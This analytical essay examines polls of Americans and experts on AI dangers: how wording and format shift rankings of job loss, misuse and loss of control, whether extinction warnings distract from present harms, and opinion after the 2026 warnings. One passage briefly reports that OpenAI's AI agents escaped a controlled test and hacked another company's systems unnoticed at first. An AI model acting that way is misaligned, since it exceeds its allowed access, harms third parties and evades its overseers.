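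The size of that lead is much less certain. It was 19 points in Quinnipiac's poll but only five in the Stevens survey, where 72% of respondents were concerned about irresponsible use of AI and 67% about AI becoming uncontrollable. "Irresponsible" use needn't be malicious, and "uncontrollable" is milder than "rogue", so both differences in wording may have narrowed the gap.

Where job loss ranks depends on the options and how people choose among them. When misuse is split into several items, job loss can rank first if people choose one item but fall behind if they choose several, as in the example of the 100 people. This doesn't prove that the format caused the difference between Anthropic's ranking and Clearer Thinking's, since both let people respond to every item. But comparing surveys that differ in their items, wording, format and samples all at once can't settle where job loss ranks.

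The broadest finding, that Americans are more negative than positive about AI, held in all five of the probability-sample surveys that Roser (2026) compared in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, but the ratio varied greatly with the question. In Pew Research Center's survey, which offered a middle answer, 52% were more concerned than excited and 9% were more excited than concerned, a ratio of more than five to one. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 55% expected more harm than good and 34% expected more good than harm, a ratio of about 1.6 to one.

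A split-sample experiment could test the place of job loss directly. One pollster would interview four random groups on the same days, with every list in random order. Two groups would see a single misuse item and two would see it split into three, and within each pair one group would choose one item and the other three. If job loss got about 35% in two groups of 1,000 people, a difference of more than

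1.96 × √[ 2 × 0.35 × 0.65 / 1,000 ] ≈ 0.042

or 4.2 points would be unlikely to be chance, before allowing for weighting. The effects in the invented example are far larger than that. A fifth and sixth group could see "rogue AI" in place of "AI that people can no longer correct or stop", to find out what the phrase adds.

Best-worst scaling goes further. It shows each respondent a series of small sets and asks for the most and the least worrying item in each. Seven concerns fit neatly into seven sets of three:

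| Set | Items |
|---|---|
| 1 | Fraud, misinformation, weapons |
| 2 | Fraud, job loss, loss of control |
| 3 | Fraud, privacy, bias |
| 4 | Misinformation, job loss, privacy |
| 5 | Misinformation, loss of control, bias |
| 6 | Weapons, job loss, bias |
| 7 | Weapons, loss of control, privacy |

When a respondent chooses the most and least worrying of three concerns, they put all three in order, which gives three comparisons. Seven sets give 21 comparisons, one for each pair of the seven concerns. A concern's score is the number of times the respondent chose it as most worrying minus the number of times they chose it as least worrying. Each concern appears in three sets, so its score can range from −3 to +3.

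Direct comparisons can reverse the order that a single choice gives. Among the 100 people, job loss beat weapons by 35 to 12 when each could choose one item. But the 25 who feared loss of control and the 40 who feared misuse all had weapons in their top three and job loss outside it, so weapons would beat job loss by 65 to 35 in a direct comparison. Splitting misuse can't change that, because fraud and misinformation take no votes from weapons when the choice is between weapons and job loss.

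The head-to-head match-ups described in Climate Power's *Research on AI Data Centers, Costs, and Pollution* come closest to this method in the recent polls, but they cover only data centres. A list as long as Anthropic's, with 20 items, would make 190 pairs, so each respondent would have to see a random subset of them.

Best-worst scores, like answers to a head-to-head question, are only relative, so a survey that uses them also needs a rating question. They also can't show whether misuse as a whole outranks job loss, because no set includes it as a single item. To make that comparison, survey designers still have to define misuse and add it to the list.

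## Ranking, strength of worry and political importance

A survey would leave unclear what people mean by ranking a danger first, even if its list of options were faultless. They may think it is the most likely harm, the worst or the soonest. They may worry about it most, or most want the government to deal with it. The same person could name a different danger for each of these meanings.

### Five meanings of a top concern

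People often expect a harm without worrying about it. In August 2025, YouGov polled nine Western countries, and in each one the most common view (45% to 66%) was that AI would destroy more jobs than it created. Yet only 16% to 27% of people in work were worried about what AI would do to their current job. A nurse, for example, may expect call centres to lay off half their staff but feel that her own job is safe. Worry about future careers was higher, at 33% to 36% in the four English-speaking countries.

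In YouGov's April 2023 poll, 46% of respondents were concerned that AI might end the human race. Rethink Priorities criticized the word "concerned" as ambiguous, because respondents could have been reporting how probable they thought that was, how bad it would be, or how anxious it made them. Rethink Priorities therefore asked 2,444 US adults about likelihood and worry separately. It estimated that 9% thought AI at least moderately likely to cause human extinction within ten years, and 22% within 50 years. But 72% worried little or not at all in their daily lives about AI's negative effects.

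Worry in that poll correlated more strongly with expecting AI to do more harm than good than with expecting extinction. Rethink Priorities suggests that people think more about losing a job than about the end of humanity because they can picture it more easily and may feel they can prepare for it. The poll's figures are probably out of date, since 48% expected more good than harm from AI in 2023, compared with 34% in Quinnipiac's March 2026 poll.

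When people decide what deserves action, they may care more about how bad a harm would be than how likely it is. Suppose a voter makes the following guesses about the next ten years, counting the damage from fraud as 1.

| Danger | Chance that it happens | Damage if it does | Chance × damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 90% | 1 | 0.9 |
| Job loss | 40% | 10 | 4 |
| Loss of control | 1% | 1,000 | 10 |

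If she worries in proportion to how likely each harm is, she worries most about fraud and hardly at all about loss of control. If she multiplies likelihood by damage, loss of control ranks first, with a score two and a half times that of job loss. She might also consider how much a government could reduce each harm. Halving fraud would reduce the expected damage by 0.45 on her scale, while safety rules that prevented only one in ten loss-of-control disasters would reduce it by 1.

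Few people do such sums, but many act as if they had. Homeowners who never lie awake over fire still insure against it.

The voter's ranking depends on her 1% estimate. If she lowered it to 0.3%, loss of control would score 3 and fall below job loss, and nobody can measure the chance well enough to say which figure is right. Two people who feel equally calm about rogue AI could therefore disagree sharply about how much the government should do about it.

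### Likely, but not a voting issue

The American magazine The Argument polled 3,008 registered voters from 29 May to 3 June 2026. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reported that 27% thought humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI, while 6% put AI among their two most important issues. A quarter of all respondents thought extinction likely but did not put AI in their top two.

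That leaves about 2% who both expected extinction and made AI a top issue. About 7% of the voters who expected extinction made AI a top issue, compared with 5% to 6% of everyone else. With rounding, the two groups may not differ. Expecting extinction seems to have made almost no difference to whether people gave AI political priority.

But the "don't care" in Jain's title goes too far, because voters could choose only two issues. A voter who chose the cost of living and health care might have put AI third.

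More people name AI as an important issue when they can name several. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) describes an AP-NORC poll of 1,119 adults from 8 to 12 October, in which 35% named AI among the most important issues in their vote, almost six times The Argument's figure. Most people in the October poll must have named more than one issue, since 85% named the economy and 84% the cost of living. This difference in format probably explains most of the gap, though public opinion may have shifted in the four months between the polls, and The Argument's poll included only registered voters.

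Even then, AI came last of the five issues that EconoTimes lists, well behind health care (69%) and the war with Iran (64%). *With Americans in a Sour Mood, Democratic Voters Are More Engaged* (Kiley, Shepard and colleagues, 2026) found a similar figure for the economy, which 84% of 3,917 registered voters called very important to their vote. Foreign policy rarely decides American elections, but 57% called it very important.

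People can also have a firm opinion on an issue without basing their vote on it. Quinnipiac University's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026) reported that 71% preferred candidates who supported stricter AI guardrails. Kiley and colleagues found that 61% of voters disliked elected officials who backed data centres in their area, while 8% liked them. These figures show which side people are on, but not how many would reject a candidate for being soft on AI companies if he also promised cheaper petrol.

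Jain and Kobe Yank-Jacobs, who discussed The Argument's results with him, think AI ranks low because its dangers remain theoretical until people see them in their own lives. They point out that voters opposed banning automation in most industries but not in software engineering or manufacturing, the two most exposed to AI. That fits their explanation but isn't strong evidence for it, because factory workers were losing jobs to machines long before AI, and voters may be more protective of those jobs.

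The parties may also be part of the reason, since an issue can decide someone's vote only if they think one candidate would handle it better. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reported that 23% of adults trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% said neither party could be trusted to do a good job. Voters in the last group could be very worried about AI and still have no reason to base their vote on it. However, Quinnipiac's polling analyst said that independents were siding with the Democrats on AI.

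Senior congressional staffers did not expect AI to matter much in the midterms. In Punchbowl News' spring survey, *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), 93% picked inflation and the cost of living as one of the three issues they thought would matter most to voters, while 6% picked AI or data centres. If members of Congress shared this view, they had little electoral reason to act on AI, even where large majorities would have approved.

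### What people want the government to do

Loss of control looks far more important when people are asked about government priorities. In the AP-NORC poll that Labow describes, about eight in ten adults gave high importance to keeping AI under human control, and about as many did to protecting workers. The poll covered 2,140 adults from a probability-based panel between 24 and 28 September, with a margin of error of 2.9 points. According to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), most also gave high importance to limiting environmental harm and growing the economy, about half to promoting innovation, and slightly fewer to competing with China.

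In Anthropic's survey, by contrast, 64% worried about job loss and 27% about AI going rogue. The two results are compatible for several reasons.

AP-NORC asked a rating question, so a person who cares a great deal about jobs and somewhat less about control could put both in the top two categories, and the combined total for those categories would hide the difference. Respondents also didn't have to give anything up for either answer. Someone who wants AI under human control might change her mind if it meant slower medical research or higher taxes.

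The hypothetical voter who gives loss of control a 1% chance would probably tell Anthropic she isn't worried about it but tell AP-NORC that preventing it is very important. She may feel safe partly because she assumes someone is already preventing it, just as airline passengers assume someone is preventing mid-air collisions.

A concern's political importance also depends on who can act on it. A worker who fears for his job can retrain or join a union, but he can't test an AI company's latest model himself. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver quoted in Fortune, named job loss as his top concern and described self-driving trucks running day and night on the interstate. He also brought up the film *Terminator* and said of AI, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it." Someone like him could easily worry most about jobs and still want the government to take charge of controlling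 AI.

Finally, "under human control" covers much more than rogue AI. It would appeal to a patient who wants a doctor to make the final decision about her treatment and to a driver tired of arguing with his insurer's chatbot, even if neither had ever thought about an AI system that resists being switched off.

A question about worry itself gave a different result from AP-NORC's near tie. *Americans want to feel in control of AI*, from the US think tank the Foundation for American Innovation, describes a head-to-head question that asked voters whether they worried more about AI disrupting the economy or about AI falling out of human control. They leaned towards the economy, though the comparison isn't exact because economic disruption is broader than job loss.

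The priorities that Labow and Fortune report don't include stopping criminals or hostile governments from using AI, so we can't tell from the poll whether people would rank that above or below human control. Similar shares of Democrats and Republicans gave high priority to human control and to protecting workers, although 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too quickly. They disagreed more about the environment and about competition with other countries.

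### Lists of what could end humanity

Every item on a list of possible causes of human extinction is equally bad, so severity, one of the five meanings, can't affect how people rank them. People who choose between nuclear war and AI on such a list are comparing how likely each is to cause extinction.

AI ranks low among possible causes of human extinction. When YouGov asked people in nine countries to pick the three most likely causes, 9% to 16% included robots or AI, while 53% to 65% included nuclear war. In Rethink Priorities' 2023 poll, 4% chose AI and 42% chose nuclear war. Climate change, an asteroid impact and a pandemic also ranked above AI. The higher percentages for AI in YouGov's 2025 poll aren't evidence that fear of AI had grown, because each person picked three causes instead of one.

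The share of people who choose AI also depends on what they think of the other items. In 2023, Democrats were far more likely than Republicans to choose climate change, and Rethink Priorities estimated that 3% of Democrats and 6% of Republicans chose AI. Some Republicans seem to have chosen AI because they had ruled out climate change, so they need not have thought AI more dangerous than Democrats did.

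These low figures seem inconsistent with the 27% of voters who told The Argument that AI was likely to cause extinction. Humanity can go extinct only once, so anyone who gives AI a more than 50% chance of causing it must think AI is the most likely cause. Yet in August 2025 no more than 16% of Americans put AI among their top three causes. Some people may have changed their minds in the nine months between the polls, and the samples differed. But many of the 27% probably used "likely" to mean a chance well below 50%, or answered without comparing AI to other causes.

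People can rank AI low on such a list and still want action on it. Someone who gives nuclear war a 5% chance of ending humanity and AI a 3% chance will choose nuclear war, but may also consider 3% intolerable. The list can't distinguish her from someone who thinks AI could never end humanity. Similarly, the 73% who told Quinnipiac in September 2026 that they were concerned about AI threatening human survival may think the chance is small.

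### Experts who picked and experts who rated

Experts also rank risks differently when the question changes. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) consulted 272 specialists in AI risk from 37 countries about 24 risks over the following five years. They used the Delphi method, in which panel members answer the same questions in several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing one another's anonymous answers and reasons between rounds. The study had three rounds, from September to November 2025.

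The panel ranked the risks by concern and by severity. Experts picked the three risks that most concerned them. To estimate the severity of each risk, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5), according to how probable they thought each level was. Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. The severity figures in the table assume that companies and governments do nothing new about AI risks.

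| Risk | Picked among top three | Average severity | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 26.8% (1st) | 3.49 | 21.0% |
| Power centralisation | 23.5% (2nd) | 3.47 | 18.0% |
| Disinformation and influence | 22.1% (3rd) | Outside the top five | – |
| Loss of consensus reality | 21.6% (joint 4th) | Outside the top five | – |
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.6% (joint 4th) | 3.49 | 21.5% |
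| Competitive dynamics | Outside the top five | 3.49 | 16.6% |
| False information | Outside the top five | 3.44 | 12.8% |
| Overreliance and unsafe use | 8th | 20th of 24 | – |

Weapons and cyberattacks, a form of misuse, narrowly led the experts' top-three picks, at 26.8% against 21.6% for the next concern. For a random sample of 272, the margin of error on that gap would be about 8 points, or somewhat less if many experts picked both, but the panel was not a random sample. The experts did not agree on a single great danger, since nearly three quarters left weapons and cyberattacks out of their top three.

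Of the risks that Saeri and colleagues discuss, overreliance moved the furthest, from 8th among the experts' picks of top concerns to 20th by severity. One reason is that different groups of experts produced the two rankings. All the experts could pick from all 24 risks, but they rated severity only in the fields where they claimed expertise, so between 34 and 163 people rated each risk. For example, a biological weapons specialist who sees her students hand their thinking over to a chatbot could pick overreliance as a top concern, but she could not rate its severity unless she also claimed expertise in it. Saeri and colleagues suggest that people may pick risks outside their own field because those risks are salient to them.

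They also suggest that the severity scale misses part of what worries experts. The scale covered ten kinds of harm, including deaths, financial loss, damage to democratic norms and loss of privacy. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the study's companion site, defines overreliance to include emotional dependence on AI and weaker social ties. Loneliness and lost skills have no obvious place among the ten. An expert could believe that millions of people will become dependent on chatbots and still have to rate the harm as minor, because it kills few people and destroys no property.

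The study can't show how much each explanation contributed. It would have helped to know whether experts who rated overreliance picked it as often as those who didn't rate it. If they did, the scale would be the more likely cause.

Averaging the severity levels can also hide differences in the risk of catastrophe. A harm that is certain to be "substantial" scores 3, and so does one with an even chance of being negligible or catastrophic. But hardly anyone would call the two equally bad, since "substantial" covers 1 to 99 casualties and "catastrophic" starts at a million deaths. False information and dangerous capabilities had similar average scores, 3.44 and 3.49, but experts gave dangerous capabilities a much higher chance of causing a catastrophe. The last column of the table is more useful to someone who cares mainly about preventing the worst outcomes.

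The 21% for weapons and cyberattacks can't be compared with voters' fears of extinction, because the study would count an AI-assisted attack that cost banks $150 billion and killed nobody as a catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues also warn that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than good forecasters do, and that people who volunteer for a study of AI risks may be more worried than other experts.

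The study's experts also estimated the chance of catastrophe if companies and governments made practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. They put it at 12% for weapons and cyberattacks, 11% for inequality and unemployment, and 9% for misalignment. Misalignment ranks below unemployment in these estimates, but the efforts would reduce its chance of catastrophe more, by 8 points, which is one of the largest drops for any risk. Saeri and colleagues caution that risks that started higher had more room to fall, so the drop doesn't prove that misalignment is easier to deal with.

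## Whether warnings and incidents change the order

Most surveys that rank AI dangers predate September 2026, when the heads of leading AI companies publicly called for a slowdown. Warnings like theirs could move loss of control up the list. Some critics think such warnings also make people care less about the harms AI is already causing, which would move those harms down.

### The distraction claim

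In 2023, the editors of *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar*, an article on how the public debates risk, responds to that editorial and quotes a similar *Washington Post* piece from a week later, in which critics complained that people who worry about extinction from AI obsess over one kind of catastrophe and ignore many others.

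They reason that attention is limited, so members of the public and ministers who read about machines wiping out humanity have less time to read about recruitment software that rejects women.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) splits the claim that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms into two premises. The first is that such talk has effects such as more hype and investment, and the second is that those effects distract people. The paper questions both, arguing that ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the investment boom and that a boom need not stop anyone from dealing with current problems. But it concedes that talk of extinction could distract people somewhat if it were very abstract, concerned only systems that don't exist yet, and explicitly played down current harms.

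### Three experiments with headlines

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the claim on 10,800 people. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. All came from Prolific, an online pool of people who sign up for studies, and the samples were balanced for ideology and gender.

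In each study, one group read five headlines with opening lines about AI as a threat to humanity, which is close to what polls call rogue AI. A second group read about immediate risks, including bias, misinformation and job loss. A third read about benefits, and a control group read no headlines. To keep the style constant, Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*. Participants then judged various outcomes of AI.

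The first study asked how likely AI was to "cause or be capable of causing" each outcome, a measure Hoes and Gilardi call "capability". They came to suspect that this question mixed up how likely an outcome was with how much it would matter, so the second study asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be. The third study used all three measures.

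The table shows how the existential headlines changed the answers, compared with no headlines.

| Judgement | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
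| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate risks | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate risks | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A P value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Researchers usually call a result significant when P is below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and if all 69 had been false, three or four would probably have passed that test by luck. They adjusted the P values upwards to allow for this.

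The headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They didn't make present harms seem less likely and, if anything, slightly raised AI's perceived capability to cause those too.

In the third study, people in every group still thought that AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones and that immediate harms were more likely. The headlines narrowed the gap in perceived capability by only about a tenth of a point on the five-point scale (0.28 − 0.18 in the first study and 0.25 − 0.12 in the third).

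Participants rated the two kinds of risk about equally for impact, even though one kind includes human extinction. The scale may partly explain this, because someone who gives mass unemployment a 9 can rate extinction only one point higher.

One result does fit the distraction claim. In the second study, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower, though the adjusted P value narrowly missed the usual threshold. The third study didn't repeat the result. Its estimate was +0.11 with an unadjusted P of 0.45, which implies a standard error of about 0.15 and a 95% interval from roughly −0.18 to +0.40. That interval falls well short of a 0.42-point drop but doesn't rule out a smaller one, such as 0.1.

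The studies differed in ways that might explain the discrepancy. Half of the second study's participants were British. Participants in the second study each rated one randomly chosen statement of each kind, while those in the third rated them all.

Hoes and Gilardi write in their results that they found no "consistent evidence" of distraction, which is a better summary than the unqualified "do not distract" in their title. Hoes was similarly careful in the University of Zurich press release *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present ones. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a blog post that cites the experiments, goes further and treats the distraction claim as simply false. It points out that Hoes dismissed extinction fears as "sci-fi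 doom" when she announced the paper, so she was hardly biased in their favour. That is a good reason to trust the result, but it doesn't show that the result holds beyond what she and Gilardi tested.

The experiments measured opinions just after people had read five headlines. Months of alarming news might have a different effect. The experiments also relied on ratings, which allow concern about every risk to rise at once, but the distraction claim is about attention, which is limited. The first two studies collected some rankings, but the test of the claim used the ratings. The published averages also combine the immediate risks, including misinformation and job loss, so they can't show whether those two changed places.

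The experiments provide even less evidence about governments. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on human-like descriptions of AI, accepts that the results count against a simple form of distraction in individuals, but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. A regulator that moves five of its 20 inspectors to extinction risks has 15 left for everything else, however worried the public remains about bias. The review also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make well-documented harms less visible.

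### An hour at Harvard

A longer and more personal warning might change people's views more than a few headlines do. On 11 March 2026, about 180 people attended a public event at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book arguing that superhuman AI would kill everyone. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers 89 of them gave before and after the event.

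Nate Soares, who co-wrote the book, spoke for about 13 minutes. He then talked for 35 minutes with Greg Kestin, a Harvard physics teacher, who raised objections, including that AI trained on human writing might understand human values more easily. The audience asked questions for the last 13 minutes.

The survey asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power if AI companies went ahead largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from 50% to 70%, which makes the change look larger than it was. People chose from seven ranges, and the median moved up by only one, from 40–60% to the next. The average, calculated from the midpoints of the ranges, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

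Most people didn't change their answer. Of the 35 who did, 29 raised it and six lowered it. Kestin and Soares calculate that this split is 3,734 times as likely if each change has a 29-in-35 probability of being upward as it is if up and down are equally probable. Chance is therefore a poor explanation, but we can't tell from this figure what caused the shift.

People who knew least about the subject moved most.

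| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Went up | Went down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The drop among experts comes from two people, so it is very weak evidence. The larger pattern makes sense, since someone who has already read the arguments has less to learn from hearing them again.

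The audience was not typical of the public. People who go to an evening talk with that title are likely to be interested in the danger already, and 93% of the audience agreed beforehand that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% in a national poll in July 2023. Afterwards, 96% agreed, and the share who strongly agreed rose from 73% to 85%. Another 40 people filled in only the first questionnaire. If people who disliked the talk were more likely to leave early or skip the second questionnaire, the rise would look bigger than it was.

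The study also had no control group of similar people who answered twice but heard a different talk, so it can't separate the effect of the arguments from the effect of being asked again. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that people may have felt pressure to give higher estimates after hearing the case for them, though the survey was anonymous. Soares also had an interest in the result, since he gave the talk and co-wrote the study.

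The event adds some evidence that an hour of argument can make newcomers more worried about extinction, at least that evening. It can't show whether AI concerns changed order, because the survey had no questions about fraud, misinformation or jobs.

### The warnings of 2026

Similar warnings reached a much larger audience in the summer and autumn of 2026. According to Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026), OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a controlled test over the summer and hacked into another company's systems, and that neither company knew at first. In early September, a researcher resigned from Anthropic over the danger to humanity. He accused the company of "gambling with our lives" (Landymore, *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, 2026). Around 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling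 on the top American AI companies to cooperate on slowing down. Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman endorsed the idea.

Public First questioned 2,064 US adults for Politico from 13 to 15 September, within days of the essay. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 17% called it "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one, for a total of 63%. Landymore adds that 22% saw a very small risk or none.

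Without the moderate group, the total falls to 37%. The word "could" also makes the 17% ambiguous. Some of them may have been almost certain that AI will destroy humanity, and others only that it would be able to. Landymore's title uses the word "terrified", but the question didn't measure that feeling.

In The Argument's poll that ended in early June, 27% of registered voters thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct. Politico's mid-September figure was more than twice as high, but this doesn't show that the fear grew over the summer, because Politico asked about risk, and people can see a moderate risk of something they consider unlikely. Politico had not asked its question before, so the result shows how common the belief was in mid-September but not whether the warnings had spread it.

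About half of respondents thought AI leaders believe their own warnings that the technology could kill everyone, while 26% thought the leaders were marketing their products. When asked what should happen next, 48% wanted to pause development and 31% wanted to continue.

Reuters and Ipsos came closer to measuring the effect of the September warnings, because they had asked one of their questions every so often since March. In a four-day poll of 1,277 adults that ended on 20 September, 39% said AI was having a negative impact on society, up from 36% in August and the highest figure so far. Each poll of that size has a margin of error of about 3 points, so the margin for the change between two of them is

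√(3² + 3²) ≈ 4.2

points. The rise is therefore too small to distinguish from chance. The August figure may also already include some reaction to the agents' break-in.

Reuters reported that most people (69%) had followed the AI companies' calls for slower development and more oversight. It also reported that 55% thought a slowdown would be good, while 13% thought it would be bad. Many people who already thought AI was harmful before the warnings would have given the same answer afterwards, even if they had become much more worried.

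### Liberals and conservatives

YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned in 2023 that AI would end humanity. By September 2026, the share had risen to 61% among liberals and was almost unchanged among conservatives, at 44%.

The three-year gap includes the spread of chatbots, a presidential election and the summer's break-in, so the change can't be credited to any one event. Still, the change shows that fear of extinction can grow a great deal in one part of the public and hardly at all in another.

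The effect of a warning may depend on who gives it. Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) describes an earlier round of tests, before the call for a slowdown, in which researchers told people to worry about catastrophic risks because Musk, Altman and Amodei did. Liberals found this argument fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. President Trump has also dismissed warnings about extinction, and his supporters may have followed his lead. Even so, in the Politico poll, 60% of his 2024 voters saw at least a moderate risk, not far below the 70% of Kamala Harris's voters who did.

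The gap between Democrats and Republicans was wider, at 24 points, in the September poll on whether AI's risks are very serious. The Economist/YouGov (2026) ran the poll from 18 to 21 September, and its published tables cover 1,401 registered voters. YouGov reported in its headline that concerns were rising quickly. The party gap alone can't confirm this, because it could be just as wide if worry were falling in both parties.

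### Jobs at the same time

Expectations of job loss rose as talk of extinction spread, which suggests that fear of one AI danger doesn't crowd out the others. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports on a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 adults from 22 to 28 June. Gallup asked a similar question about the next ten years, rather than Pew's 20, and published the results in *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026).

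| Question | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Pew: AI will lead to fewer US jobs | 64% (2024) | 71% (2026) |
| Pew: the same, adults under 30 | 61% (2024) | 73% (2026) |
| Gallup: AI will reduce the number of US jobs | 73% (2025) | 79% (2026) |
| Gallup: the same, adults under 30 | 62% (2025) | 75% (2026) |
| Gallup: AI does more harm than good | 31% (2025) | 39% (2026) |
| YouGov: concerned about AI ending humanity, liberals | 42% (2023) | 61% (2026) |
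| YouGov: the same, conservatives | 45% (2023) | 44% (2026) |

The September warnings can't explain Pew's increase, because its interviews ended in June. Not every measure has risen steadily. In 2023, 40% of Gallup's respondents thought AI did more harm than good, and the latest rise only returned the share to about that level.

On Pew's broadest question about AI, the share of Americans who were more concerned than excited rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, after ChatGPT appeared. It hardly changed after that and was 52% again in 2026. While the total held steady, the share rose from 42% to 55% among adults under 30 and fell from 59% to 47% among people aged 50 to 64.

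These trends show that several fears can grow over the same period, though the job questions measure what people expect, which isn't always what they worry about. Separate polls also can't prove that both fears grew in the same people. Young adults account for much of the change on jobs, and liberals for the change on extinction. Many people belong to both groups, but a conservative student could have become more pessimistic about work without becoming more worried about extinction. Clearer Thinking's survey makes a link more plausible, since people who were more worried than average about one AI danger tended to be more worried about the rest.

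### A change in level, but not in order

No published survey appears to have asked the same ranking question both before and after the events of summer and autumn 2026. The polls therefore show that some worries have grown, but not that the ranking has changed.

People can become much more worried about a risk without ranking it any higher. Suppose a woman rates her worry about fraud at 8 out of 10, job loss at 7 and rogue AI at 4, then raises rogue AI to 6 after the September news. A rating question would record the change, but a ranking question would not, because rogue AI would still come third.

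News about rogue AI may also make people more worried about misuse. Someone who reads that OpenAI's agents hacked a company during a test could conclude that AI is hard to control, or that criminals will soon be able to use it for skilled hacking. If they draw both conclusions, they will worry more about both misalignment and misuse, and the gap between the two may stay the same.

In a head-to-head question that the Quinnipiac University Poll published on 30 September, harm by people using AI led harm by autonomous agents by 19 points. This is the closest thing to a ranking from after the warnings, and it suggests that they hadn't put autonomous AI first, at least in that format. The warnings may have narrowed the lead, but there is no August result to compare it with. AP-NORC's near tie between human control and workers' jobs as government priorities also lacks an August result for comparison.

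Other surveys could serve as a baseline if their pollsters repeated them:

- YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect* has ratings from before the warnings for misinformation, privacy and the end of the human race, though for technology in general.
- YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) has the list of possible causes of human extinction. It could show whether AI has risen among those causes, but not whether it has overtaken fraud or job loss.
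- Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) has answers to the same AI questions from February–March and June–July, from a probability-based panel. The second round ended on 19 July, so a third could show what has changed since.

A panel has a particular advantage here. The margin of error for Quinnipiac's 19-point lead is about 6 points. If Quinnipiac asked a fresh sample of the same size next year, the margin for the change in the lead would be √(6² + 6²), or about 8.5 points, and a fall from 19 points to 12 could be chance. If it could interview the same people again, and their answers in the two rounds had a correlation of 0.6, the margin would shrink to

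8.5 × √(1 − 0.6) ≈ 5.4

points, and the same fall would be too large to put down to chance.

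## What the ranking implies for AI safety campaigns

Groups that campaign on AI safety want rules against disasters such as loss of control, a danger that most surveys place below crime, propaganda or unemployment. Some campaigners conclude that they should open with a harm people already worry about. Their argument has four premises:

- People rank near harms, such as job loss and fraud, above loss of control.
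- People act on the concerns they rank high.
- Concern about near harms carries over to rules that also reduce catastrophic risk.
- Messages about extinction persuade fewer people than messages about near harms.

If all four premises are true, even a campaigner who worries most about extinction should talk to the public about jobs. Polls that rank worries can support only the premise about ranking. The other three concern what people do, what laws cover and what changes minds, so they need different evidence.

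### The Seismic Foundation's survey

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 10 November 2025) makes the argument most fully. Philip Trippenbach and Isabella Scala work for the Seismic Foundation, a non-profit that tries to make the public care about AI. Their co-authors work for Blue State, a campaign agency, and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. All four want to prevent an AI catastrophe, so they had no obvious reason to want extinction messages to fail. But the foundation had already committed itself to everyday harms. Three months before the message test, it announced its *On the Razor's Edge* (2025) in a press release headlined "As AI Hits Home, the Public Is Ready to Mobilize".

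Trippenbach and colleagues claim that when few voters care about an issue, lobbyists and insiders decide it. The researchers expect these groups to decide in favour of faster AI development. Campaigners therefore have to get more voters to care about AI before they can win strong rules.

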